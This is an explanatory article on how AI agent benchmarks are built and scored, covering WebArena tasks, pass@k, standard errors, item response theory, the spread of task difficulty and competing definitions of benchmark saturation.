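# Benchmark Difficulty and the Ability to Tell AI Models Apart

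## How AI agents are tested and scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to several AI models under the same conditions to compare them. For a language model that only answers questions, a benchmark is much like an exam. A growing number of benchmarks test agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, for instance to find an order in an online shop or repair a faulty program. Each model usually gets one score, and people rank the models by it. The ranking's usefulness depends on how hard the tasks are for those models. If every model completes nearly all the tasks, or hardly any, their scores will be close even if the models differ a good deal in ability.

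A language model produces text and cannot click or type by itself, so an agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits during a test. The harness gives the model the current page or terminal output, carries out the action the model writes, and ends the run when the model outputs that it is finished or runs out of steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. Two teams that run the same model in different harnesses are therefore, strictly speaking, testing different agents.

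### One task from start to score

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced what has become a central benchmark for web agents. It has 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's administration pages, all filled with data from real sites. The copies run on the tester's own computers, and a script resets them to the same starting state. Live websites change their content and put up CAPTCHAs, so two agents tested on them a month apart would not face the same test. Some benchmarks still use live websites for realism, such as BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the open web.

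ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a corrected release of the WebArena benchmark, documents one task and its scoring. The agent starts on the shop's administration site and is told to get the monthly count of successful orders from January to May 2023. In a typical WebArena harness, the model sees each page as a simplified, numbered list of its elements. It replies with one action, such as clicking element 1582 or typing text into a search field. The harness performs the action in the browser and sends back the new page, and the loop repeats. For this task, the agent has to find the successful orders from those five months and count them by month. It then submits an answer in a set format that gives the type of operation (retrieval), the status (success) and the data, which is 12 orders in January, 7 in February, 5 in March, 9 in April and 5 in May.

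A checker then decides whether the run succeeded. A checker can be a program, an answer key or a judge, and here it is a program with a stored answer. It converts the agent's reply to a standard form, so that "Jan" and "January" count as the same month, and compares it with the stored answer. All five counts match, so the run scores 1.0. Any mismatch would have scored 0.0, even if the agent had got four months right. The log also includes a recording of the traffic between browser and site, so other people can score the run again later without rebuilding the site.

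Many tasks require a change to the site rather than an answer. One WebArena task is to post a question on the forum about whether a person needs a car in New York. The checker finds the newest post, confirms that its address is in the "nyc" section and searches its text for the phrase "a car in NYC". The score depends on the final state of the site, whatever the agent reports. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking, where the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. Zhou and colleagues also included some impossible tasks, such as finding a shop's telephone number that appears nowhere on the site. The correct response to these is to report that the task cannot be done.

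Those impossible tasks showed how much the harness can affect a score. With an instruction to stop if it believed a task was impossible, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and completed 11.70% of the whole set. Without that instruction, it completed 14.41%. The checker can also affect a score. According to *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a study of a 165-task subset, details such as output formatting can change the verdict on a run even when the agent achieves the same result.

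### Success rates, repeated attempts and leaderboards

Benchmarks usually summarize these verdicts as a success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes. *TimeWarp* (2026), a later web benchmark, describes it as the standard measure in the field. GPT-4's success rate of 14.41% on WebArena means it completed 117 of the 812 tasks. Five computer science students who tried 170 of the tasks completed 78.24% of them, and half of their failures came from misread instructions, incomplete answers or half-finished operations.

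Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore run each task several times. The average success rate over single attempts is called pass@1. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. An agent that completes a task 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98% on it and a pass^3 of about 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one good result is enough and pass^k for an agent that serves customers, who expect the agent to work every time.

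These figures can also distinguish agents with the same pass@1. For example, one agent might always complete half the tasks and never the other half, while another completes every task half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but on the best of three attempts the first stays at 50% and the second reaches 87.5%. Comparing one model's best-of-several score with another's single-attempt score is therefore unfair.

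A leaderboard lists agents in order of score. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives an example from a software-engineering benchmark. Two Anthropic models led, Claude Fable 5 with a pass@1 of 65.5% and Opus 4.8 with 45.3%. The next three models scored 41.5%, 41.3% and 40.8%. Mercor reported a margin of a little over 6 points for every score, so the order of the last three carries almost no information.

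Benchmark scores depend on a model's settings as well as its ability. Current models have an effort setting, which controls how much work they put into a task. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports results for FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at the "Xhigh" setting, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at "Medium". More effort does not always raise the score. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than at Xhigh. Scores also depend on how testers handle refusals. Fable 5 declined 9% of the questions on one exam for safety reasons. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, it ranked at or near the top when an older model answered the questions it refused, but dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures.

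### How far chance can move a score

A success rate comes from a limited number of tasks, and another set of equally hard tasks would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a success rate s on n independent tasks, with one attempt at each, it is

√(s(1−s)/n).

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. If the results of agents A and B vary independently, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is larger than either agent's own standard error. Statisticians commonly look for a difference of about two standard errors before ruling out chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked through these formulas for language models and urged developers to publish standard errors with their scores.

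Suppose agent A completes 80 of a benchmark's 160 tasks (50%) and agent B completes 96 (60%). The standard errors are 4.0 and 3.9 points, and the standard error of the difference is 5.5 points. B's ten-point lead is 1.8 standard errors, not quite enough to conclude that B is better. But because both agents attempted the same tasks, testers can also compare their results task by task. If B completed 24 tasks that A failed, A completed 8 that B failed, and they had the same result on the other 128, the standard error of the difference drops to 3.4 points and B's lead becomes nearly three standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this pairing, combined with averaging over repeated answers, significantly reduces the smallest difference that testers can detect between typical pairs of models.

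Leaderboards normally show only total scores, so readers cannot compare two models task by task. On Mercor's leaderboard, the margins of error of two neighbouring models combine to roughly 9 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, chance is very unlikely to explain Fable 5's 20-point lead, but it could easily explain the 3.8-point gap between second and third place.

Published margins of error are often too narrow because the formula treats tasks as more independent than they are. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, with different names or products filled in, and an agent that can handle one version of a template is more likely to handle the others. The paper on the corrected release, *WebArena Verified*, therefore averages results within each template first. Counting several attempts at one task as separate tasks is a similar mistake. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software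 library for such comparisons, notes that properly corrected standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical testing pipelines were 40 to 60% too small. Extra attempts make the result on each task more reliable, but they cannot remove the error altogether because they don't add tasks to the sample.

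### Who needs the models told apart

Buyers need to know whether two models with similar scores are equally capable. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 at high effort cost an average of $6.72 per task, according to Franzen, while Opus 5.5 at maximum effort cost $12.82 for a nearly identical score, despite charging half as much per token. If the models are equally capable, a buyer can simply choose the one that costs less per task. But if the test is unable to separate them, a company that does this may save money on easy jobs and then find that it has the weaker model for hard ones.

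Anyone tracking AI progress has the same need over a longer period. GPT-4 scored 14.41% on WebArena in 2023, and Steel.dev's *WebArena* page, a software vendor's tracker, now lists a top score of 71.6%. The benchmark could record such a large gain because the best agent started far below the maximum score, but it has much less room to record further gains.

Safety decisions also rest partly on such comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two versions. The version for general use has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Developers test models in those fields before release, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the biological and cyber evaluations for the next version. A tie between the new model and the old one could suggest that the existing safeguards are still adequate,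 but it is poor evidence if the tasks were so easy that both models were bound to pass.

### Tests outgrown and replaced

Harder question-and-answer benchmarks have replaced older ones several times as models improved. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes the early rounds. MMLU had about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, on which untrained people scored 34.5% and experts, by its creators' estimate, 89.8%. As models' scores levelled off, another team built MMLU-Pro, which offered ten answer options instead of four and dropped 5,886 questions that most of a panel of eight models had answered correctly. GPQA had 448 science questions, on which specialists scored 65% and skilled outsiders with web access 34%. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA's strictest subset from its composite index as saturated, meaning that the top models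 all scored near the ceiling. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, was released in 2025. The page *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored 56.8% on it without tools and 64.7% with web search and other tools. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index with a refined 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond, and the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists the original under "Legacy Evaluations".

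High scores on an old test may also come from contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. Contamination can raise a score without a matching gain in ability. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. Models from at least one of these companies had reached 80% on 27 of them, and 60% of the rest dated from 2025. Deveci and Ataman concluded that nobody generally knows how much of a rise in scores comes from better models and how much from contamination. An agent with web access can also look up answers during the test. For the Mythos Preview run with tools, the testers blocked websites known to discuss the questions (see the page *Humanity's Last Exam*). They also used a second model to search the transcripts for copied answers, which they marked wrong.

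The measured gap between two models can depend on the benchmark. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* reproduces Anthropic's results for two coding benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. On the harder FrontierCode Diamond, they scored 29.3% and 13.4%. If each benchmark had 100 tasks and allowed one attempt, the first gap would be about one standard error, which is effectively a tie. The second would be nearly three. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5's lead widens on long, complex tasks.

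Whole rankings can shift in the same way. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. The firm had added harder tests and kept more of the questions private, so difficulty and contamination may both have contributed. Two models can tie because the tasks are easy, there are too few tasks, the checker is faulty, or the models are equally good, and the scores look alike in all these cases.

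## Why a test separates only models close to its own difficulty

Item response theory, a branch of statistics from educational testing, describes how a test's difficulty limits the differences it can reveal. It places each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability on the same scale. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), Lalor and colleagues introduced it to language processing in 2016, when they measured systems by estimated ability instead of accuracy.

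### Ability, difficulty and the chance of success

The simplest version is the Rasch model, or one-parameter model. It gives the chance P that an AI model of ability θ completes a task of difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−b))

A model's chance of success depends only on the margin θ − b, its ability minus the task's difficulty. The chance is 50% at a margin of zero, 73% at one unit, 88% at two and 95% at three. At one unit below the task's difficulty, it is 27%. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ−b). Each extra unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting point.

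Researchers cannot observe θ or b directly, so they estimate them from a grid of results, with a row for each model and a column for each task. They search for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed passes and failures most probable. This requires each model's result on each task, and *Agent psychometrics* notes that many major agent benchmarks do not publish these results.

The Rasch model treats all tasks as equally good at telling strong models from weak ones. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and adds a discrimination, a, for each task:

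P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ−b))

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tabulate how success rates vary with a task's discrimination, a. When a = 3, a model one unit below the task's difficulty succeeds 5% of the time and a model one unit above it succeeds 95% of the time. When a = 0.5, the same two models succeed 38% and 62% of the time. Low discrimination can have several causes. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *MetaEval*, point to questions that weak models can answer through shortcuts, and warn that these make a ranking depend on which of them happen to be in the test.

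Two more numbers complete the usual set. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a four-parameter version:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ−b))

Here c is the chance of succeeding by guessing, about 0.25 for a question with four options and close to zero for most agent tasks. The upper limit d is the highest chance of success that even a very strong model can have. It falls below 1 when a question is too vague to have a clear answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues found low values of d in two sets of science questions, TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites a 1981 report by Barton and Lord on this upper limit.

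The numbers on the scale have meaning only within the fit that produced them. *BRIDGE* (2026) explains that shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change any predictions, so researchers fix it by convention, for instance by setting the average ability to zero. An ability of 4 in one study may therefore not be comparable to an ability of 4 in another.

### Why a coin flip is the most informative result

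Suppose a model's ability rises by a small amount. Its chance of success on a task rises by that amount times the slope of the curve, which for the two-parameter model is aP(1−P). A single pass or fail is a noisy sign of this change, with a variance of P(1−P). Information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

I = [aP(1−P)]² / [P(1−P)] = a²P(1−P)

The product P(1−P) equals ¼ − (P − ½)², so it is largest when P is one half, which happens when ability equals difficulty. This makes sense because testers learn almost nothing from seeing a model pass if they could already predict that it would.

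A task gives less information about a model as the model's success rate moves away from 50%, and the drop is quick. A task that the model completes 95% of the time gives 19% as much information as an equally discriminating task that it completes half the time, and one that it completes 99% of the time gives 4%. Testers would need about five tasks at 95%, or 25 at 99%, to replace one at 50%. The same figures apply to tasks that the model completes 5% or 1% of the time.

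Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe a proof-writing problem from ProofGrid, their set of logic problems, with a discrimination of 1.53 and a difficulty of 1.19. The problem gives 0.58 units of information for a model with an ability of 1.2, roughly that of Gemini 3, but only 0.07 for a model at −1.0, roughly the level of Grok-3. It is therefore very useful for comparing strong models but almost no help in comparing weak ones.

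Even a task with high discrimination separates only models close to its own difficulty. Doubling the discrimination, a, quadruples the information at the peak but also narrows the peak. For a model two units from the task's difficulty, a task with a = 2 gives less information (0.07) than a task with a = 1 (0.10).

Guessing also reduces the information a question provides. With c = 0.25, a question is most informative for models that answer it correctly 68% of the time, and even then it provides 38% less information than an open question with the same discrimination provides at its peak. An upper limit below 1 lowers the most informative success rate instead, to about 41% when d = 0.9 without guessing.

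If tasks are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For a model with a 50% chance of solving each task, a hundred tasks with a = 1 give 25 units of information, so the standard error is about 0.2 on the ability scale.

### Three models and three tests

In this example, three models have abilities of 0, 2 and 4, and three tests each have 100 equally hard tasks. Each model attempts each task once, the Rasch model holds, and all results are independent.

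On the easy test, every task has a difficulty of −1. The strongest model's chance of solving each task is 1/(1 + e^−5), or 99.3%. The middle model's is 1/(1 + e^−3), or 95.3%. The standard errors of their scores are 0.8 and 2.1 points, which combine to 2.3 points for the difference. The 4.1-point gap between their scores is therefore 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two. The table gives the same calculation for all three tests.

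| Difficulty of every task | Score at θ = 0 | Score at θ = 2 | Score at θ = 4 | Gap between lower two, in standard errors | Gap between top two, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 95% | 99% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5% | 27% | 73% | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The top two models differ by two units of ability in every row. They look tied on the easy test but clearly differ on the test with b = 3. The easy test would need about 1,700 tasks to separate them as clearly as 100 tasks at b = 3 do. The hardest test cannot separate the two weaker models, which complete about zero and two tasks, although one is far more capable than the other.

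Scores on real tests show the same contrast. On MATH 500, a set of maths problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou list 87.6% for GPT-4.1, 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 91.5% for DeepSeek 3.1. On one of their proof-writing tasks, the same models score 35%, 94% and 49%. Gemini trails DeepSeek by half a point on MATH 500 but leads it by 45 points on the proof task. Difficulty probably explains only part of this change, because writing a formal proof is a different skill from finding a numerical answer.

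### How steady progress turns into an S-shaped curve

The same arithmetic applies to one developer's models over time. Suppose each generation gains one unit of ability, from 0 up to 6, and all of them take the test with b = 3. Their scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains between generations are 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points.

The odds of success grew by the same factor with each generation. But someone who saw only the first four scores would conclude that progress was accelerating, and someone who saw only the last four, that it was coming to an end. A harder test would show that progress has continued. On tasks with b = 6, the last three generations score 12%, 27% and 50%, so the gains are still growing.

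"Steady" here means steady on the ability scale, which is a convention. The formula does not guarantee that a unit of ability takes the same research effort, or has the same practical value, at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Scores near the ceiling can flatten whether or not progress has really slowed.

### Fits to real agents and models

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of 11 agents on a security test. The agents had to find and repair security flaws planted in 250 real code repositories, without being told what or where the flaws were. Each agent attempted every task four times, and a repair passed only if it blocked the attack and the software still worked.

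The agents fall into three tiers. The top tier is Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, which have success rates from 67.1% down to 64.2%, with overlapping margins of error. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7 form the middle tier, and five others form the lower one. On the task of median difficulty, the fit predicts success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for the three tiers, so each tier is about 0.8 units of ability below the one above. On a task three units easier, it would predict 99%, 97% and 94%, so a benchmark made only of such tasks would hardly separate the tiers.

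Sixty-six of the 250 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) have an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so the fit gives even that agent less than a 50% chance on each of them. So the tasks being too easy does not explain why the four leaders are tied. They may be about equally good, or the benchmark may have too few tasks to separate them. The standard error of each score is up to 3 points, about as large as the spread among the four. Their order also depends on which tasks are used. Gemini 4 Argon leads on the 100 public tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder share the lead on the 150 private ones.

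The fit estimates difficulty poorly at the extremes. There were 20 tasks that no agent completed. The results show that these tasks are hard but give almost no information about how hard they are, since one might need slightly more ability than any agent has and another far more.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues found a much worse match between tests and models. They fitted their four-parameter model to the results of 12 language models on 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. The hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. Today's models are far stronger than those 12.

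The same team then tested whether information is a good guide to choosing questions. They ranked the models using different sets of questions and compared each ranking with one based on people's preferences in public head-to-head votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Among the strong models, all 41,871 questions gave an agreement of only 0.24, while the 1,000 most informative gave 0.90. A thousand questions chosen only for high discrimination gave 0.38, and the strong models all scored the same on them. Those questions were steepest at abilities below those of the strong models, so they separated weak models from strong ones but could not separate the strong ones from each other.

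The size of the improvement is uncertain because the comparison covered only a handful of strong models, and the team estimated the questions' information from the same models it then ranked. But the formula does predict an improvement, and the result implies that adding questions of the wrong difficulty does little to separate the models at the top of a leaderboard.

### A benchmark as a spread of difficulties

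No real benchmark has tasks of a single difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give each task a position z from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If s(z) is a model's chance of success at difficulty z, its expected score on n tasks is

S = (1/n) Σ s(zᵢ)

Similarly, one model's lead over another is the average difference Δ(z) between their curves over the difficulties the benchmark happens to contain. This average can go wrong in two ways.

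The first is that the benchmark gives too much weight to the wrong difficulties. On a test with 80 tasks at b = −1 and 20 at b = 3, the earlier models with abilities of 2 and 4 score 82% and 94%. With 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, they score 41% and 78%, so the stronger model's lead grows from 12 points to 38. The first test would mislead someone who wants an agent for hard work, even though every task in it is sound.

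Sun and colleagues put a limit on this distortion. Let W be the average distance that tasks would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn the benchmark's spread into the spread the user cares about. (Mathematicians call it the 1-Wasserstein distance.) Let L be the fastest rate at which the lead Δ(z) changes with difficulty. Then

|lead on the benchmark − lead on the target spread| ≤ L × W

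Suppose, for example, that L is 0.5, so the lead could change by at most 50 points over the whole range of difficulty. MATH-500 is 0.164 away from an even spread, so a lead measured on it could differ by up to 8 points from the lead on an evenly spread test. A model that leads by more than that on MATH-500 must also lead on the evenly spread test.

Users often have no particular target in mind. Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread of difficulty is then the safest choice, because it is the only one that cannot understate a model's average lead, wherever on the difficulty scale that lead arises.

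The second problem is a gap, a stretch of the difficulty scale with no tasks in it. If a model improves only within a band of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, the whole improvement may fall inside that gap, and no number of repeated runs will detect it. A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then report an improvement 5% of the time, the same as if the model had not improved. If the band is wider than the largest gap, it contains at least one task, and enough repeated runs will detect the change.

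That theorem covers the worst case, but real improvements are rarely so narrow. Under the Rasch model, a gain in ability raises the chance of success at every difficulty, so a gap in task difficulty can shrink the measured gain without eliminating it. If half of a benchmark's tasks are at b = 0 and half are at b = 6, the seven generations from before score 25%, 37%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 63% and 75%. Progress seems to slow in the middle and then pick up again only because the benchmark has no tasks between the two difficulties.

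Sun and colleagues measured both problems in 25 benchmarks. For the question-and-answer sets they ran 12 open models, with between 1.7 and 397 billion parameters. For the agent benchmarks they used published results of 15 to 66 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with one attempt per task. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from an even spread, and eight had a gap covering at least a tenth of the range. Three of the agent benchmarks were GAIA (questions for general assistants), CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing the results of published research) and SWE-bench-Mini (a small set of real software faults to repair):

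| Benchmark | Tasks | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.363 |
| SWE-bench-Mini | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0.469 |

The tasks in the two smaller benchmarks cover the difficulty range quite evenly, but on SWE-bench-Mini five gaps take up nearly half of it. Wide gaps are expected with only 50 tasks, and agent tasks are expensive to build and run. However, size is not the only cause, because HumanEval has 164 short programming exercises and its largest gap is still 0.165.

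These figures do not show whether a benchmark is hard enough to separate the strongest models. Sun and colleagues rescaled the difficulties separately for each benchmark, so 1 stands for that benchmark's own hardest task. A benchmark's tasks could be evenly spread in difficulty, with no large gaps, and still all be below the ability of the best current agents. The range above the hardest task, where those agents differ most, does not count as a gap.

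The same limit applies to BenchFill, the team's proposed repair. For each large gap in difficulty, a language model rewrites nearby questions, aiming for the gap's midpoint. The 12 test models then attempt each new version. Because their abilities are already known, their results show where the new question falls on the original scale. The versions closest to the midpoint become the starting points for the next round, for up to eight rounds. People check the best version before adding it to the benchmark.

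BenchFill added three questions to each of eight benchmarks, which shrank the three largest gaps in difficulty by 33% on average. Perfectly placed questions would have shrunk them by 35%. None of the eight was an agent benchmark. Because BenchFill works between existing tasks, it lets a test measure more finely within its current range but doesn't make the test harder.

Removing questions can also help. Sun and colleagues cut eight maths benchmarks down to a more even spread and compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while cutting the same number of questions at random left it at about 0.90. Minerva-Math changed the most, rising from 0.60 to 0.79.

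### Whether one ability scale is enough

All this assumes that each model has a single ability. If so, at least in the Rasch model, a stronger model has a better chance than a weaker one on every task, so changing the mix of difficulties can widen or narrow its lead but cannot reverse it. If models have several distinct abilities, a harder test may separate two models because it requires a different skill, and their order may change.

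The case for a single scale looks strong at the level of whole benchmarks. Researchers test it with factor analysis, which looks for the fewest hidden abilities, or factors, that can explain the correlations between scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, but also finds up to three factors that are stronger than expected by chance. Earlier studies that Kearns (2026) reviews in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* also disagree on the number. One found three factors, and another found a general ability plus one more.

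When one factor explains a large share of the variation in benchmark scores, this can partly reflect the choice of models. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so any sample that mixes old and new ones will show strong correlations between benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested this with 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the sample is too small to rule out chance as the reason for the drop.

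Zhu also tried to predict models' scores on benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step tool use from their other scores. A single average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear, although it disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. A single scale therefore captures most of the difference between one generation of models and the next. It is less reliable for comparing two models released in the same month, because their remaining differences may lie mostly in particular skills.

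Pairs of benchmarks can also be exceptions to a strong overall pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that one component explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. It also finds almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, though MMLU-Pro was not one of the five.

The evidence that one ability explains results is more mixed within a single benchmark. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that one ability governs all planning tasks and reports evidence for two abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) rejects a single factor for HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests. Models' responses to requests to reproduce copyrighted text followed a separate pattern. Arkoudas and Batzoglou fitted separate scales to different families of problems in one of their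 proof-writing tasks. A model that knows the trick for one problem in a family tends to solve the others, which violates the theory's further assumption that results are independent once ability is known. WebArena's templated tasks may violate this assumption for the same reason.

Sun and colleagues compared their one-parameter fits with two-parameter fits using a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters, and the one-parameter fits scored better on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. Most of their fits with two or three abilities did not reach stable values. These results only weakly support a single ability, because a dozen models may be too few to reveal a second one even if it exists.

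CWE-bench is the most direct test on current agents. Of its ten classes of security flaw, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each lead three, Gemini 4 Argon leads two, Muse Wonder leads one, and one is tied. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that a benchmark covering only a few classes could rank agents differently. That may be right, but each class has only 17 to 40 tasks, and four equally good agents would split the classes in much the same way by chance.

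The team also reports that Opus 5.5 completed 33 tasks on which Astra failed all four attempts, while Astra completed 17 on which Opus failed all four. Some of these splits are also bound to be luck. If two equally capable agents each have a 20% chance of completing a task on any attempt, then on nearly a quarter of such tasks the first will succeed at least once in four attempts while the second fails all four.

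A difference in consistency is harder to represent with a single number for ability. Opus had mixed results, passing some attempts and failing others, on 66 tasks, while Astra did on only 44. Agents of nearly equal ability should have mixed results on roughly the same number of tasks. Astra seems to be more reliable on the tasks it can do and less likely to gain from another try.

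## When a benchmark counts as saturated

Researchers use the word "saturated" in at least three ways. Some mean that the best model has passed a fixed score, some that it has matched human performance, and others that the benchmark no longer separates the top models. The same benchmark can be saturated by one definition and not by another, so a claim of saturation means little unless the reader knows which definition is meant.

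### A fixed score

A fixed threshold is the easiest rule to apply because it needs only one published result. Deveci and Ataman counted a benchmark as saturated once any model they covered had reached 80%, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* sets the threshold at 90%. But the best model's score doesn't show how close the other models' scores are.

LiveBench is a question set that is updated regularly to limit contamination. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that its top five models all scored about 79%, within 1.09 points of each other. LiveBench would not count as saturated under a rule that sets the threshold at 80%, but its scores give a buyer almost no reason to choose one of the five over another.

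The rule can also fail in the other direction. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists published scores on BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 91.2%, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 77.1% and the Indian model Sarvam-105B 49.5%. The best score is well past 80%, but the test still separates these three models easily.

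One variation depends on how most of the models score instead of how the best one does. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose, and treated a dataset as saturated when more than half of the models exceeded 80%. On SNIPS, which has only seven kinds of request, 32 models exceeded 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% despite very poor results on the other datasets. This criterion is less sensitive to a single strong model, but it still doesn't account for how the scores above 80% are spread. If 32 models were spaced evenly between 81% and 99%, they would be easy to rank on a large test.

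### Human-level performance

The second definition, human-level performance, depends on which humans take the test. On MMLU, experts' estimated score is 55 points higher than untrained people's, so the benchmark could have counted as saturated at two very different stages of AI progress.

The human baseline of a newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, involves similar choices. The benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed it, so a typical person would probably not complete every game. An agent's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with a fairly efficient person, for instance the third-best of five people who finished the level. Using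 the most efficient person instead would lower the score of every agent below the scoring cap.

Models that have passed a good human baseline may still differ from each other. Specialists scored 65% on the science questions of GPQA. On GPQA Diamond, its strictest subset, Agarwal and Jain list 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.2% for Inkling and 78.7% for Sarvam-105B. The comparison is rough because the human figure is for the full set. But even if specialists scored 80% on the subset, the two best models would both beat them and still be about seven points apart. Akhtar and colleagues reject the human-level definition for this reason, and because human baselines are often missing or measured inconsistently.

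### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score that models can reach in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnated.

Without the second condition, a benchmark that is far too hard would count as saturated. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in early 2026, the four models on its leaderboard scored 0.50%, 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.10%. They were tied because they failed nearly everything. A stagnated benchmark can start separating models again, as this one did within months. Agarwal and Jain list 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in August, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in September.

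The scores rose because of changes to the harness as well as better models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores partly to the official harness. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense the history of a long run. According to EconoTimes (2026), Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize ran it in a different harness, called Provider Adapter. Because Astra saturates the benchmark in only one of these two harnesses, a finding of saturation applies only to the harness used.

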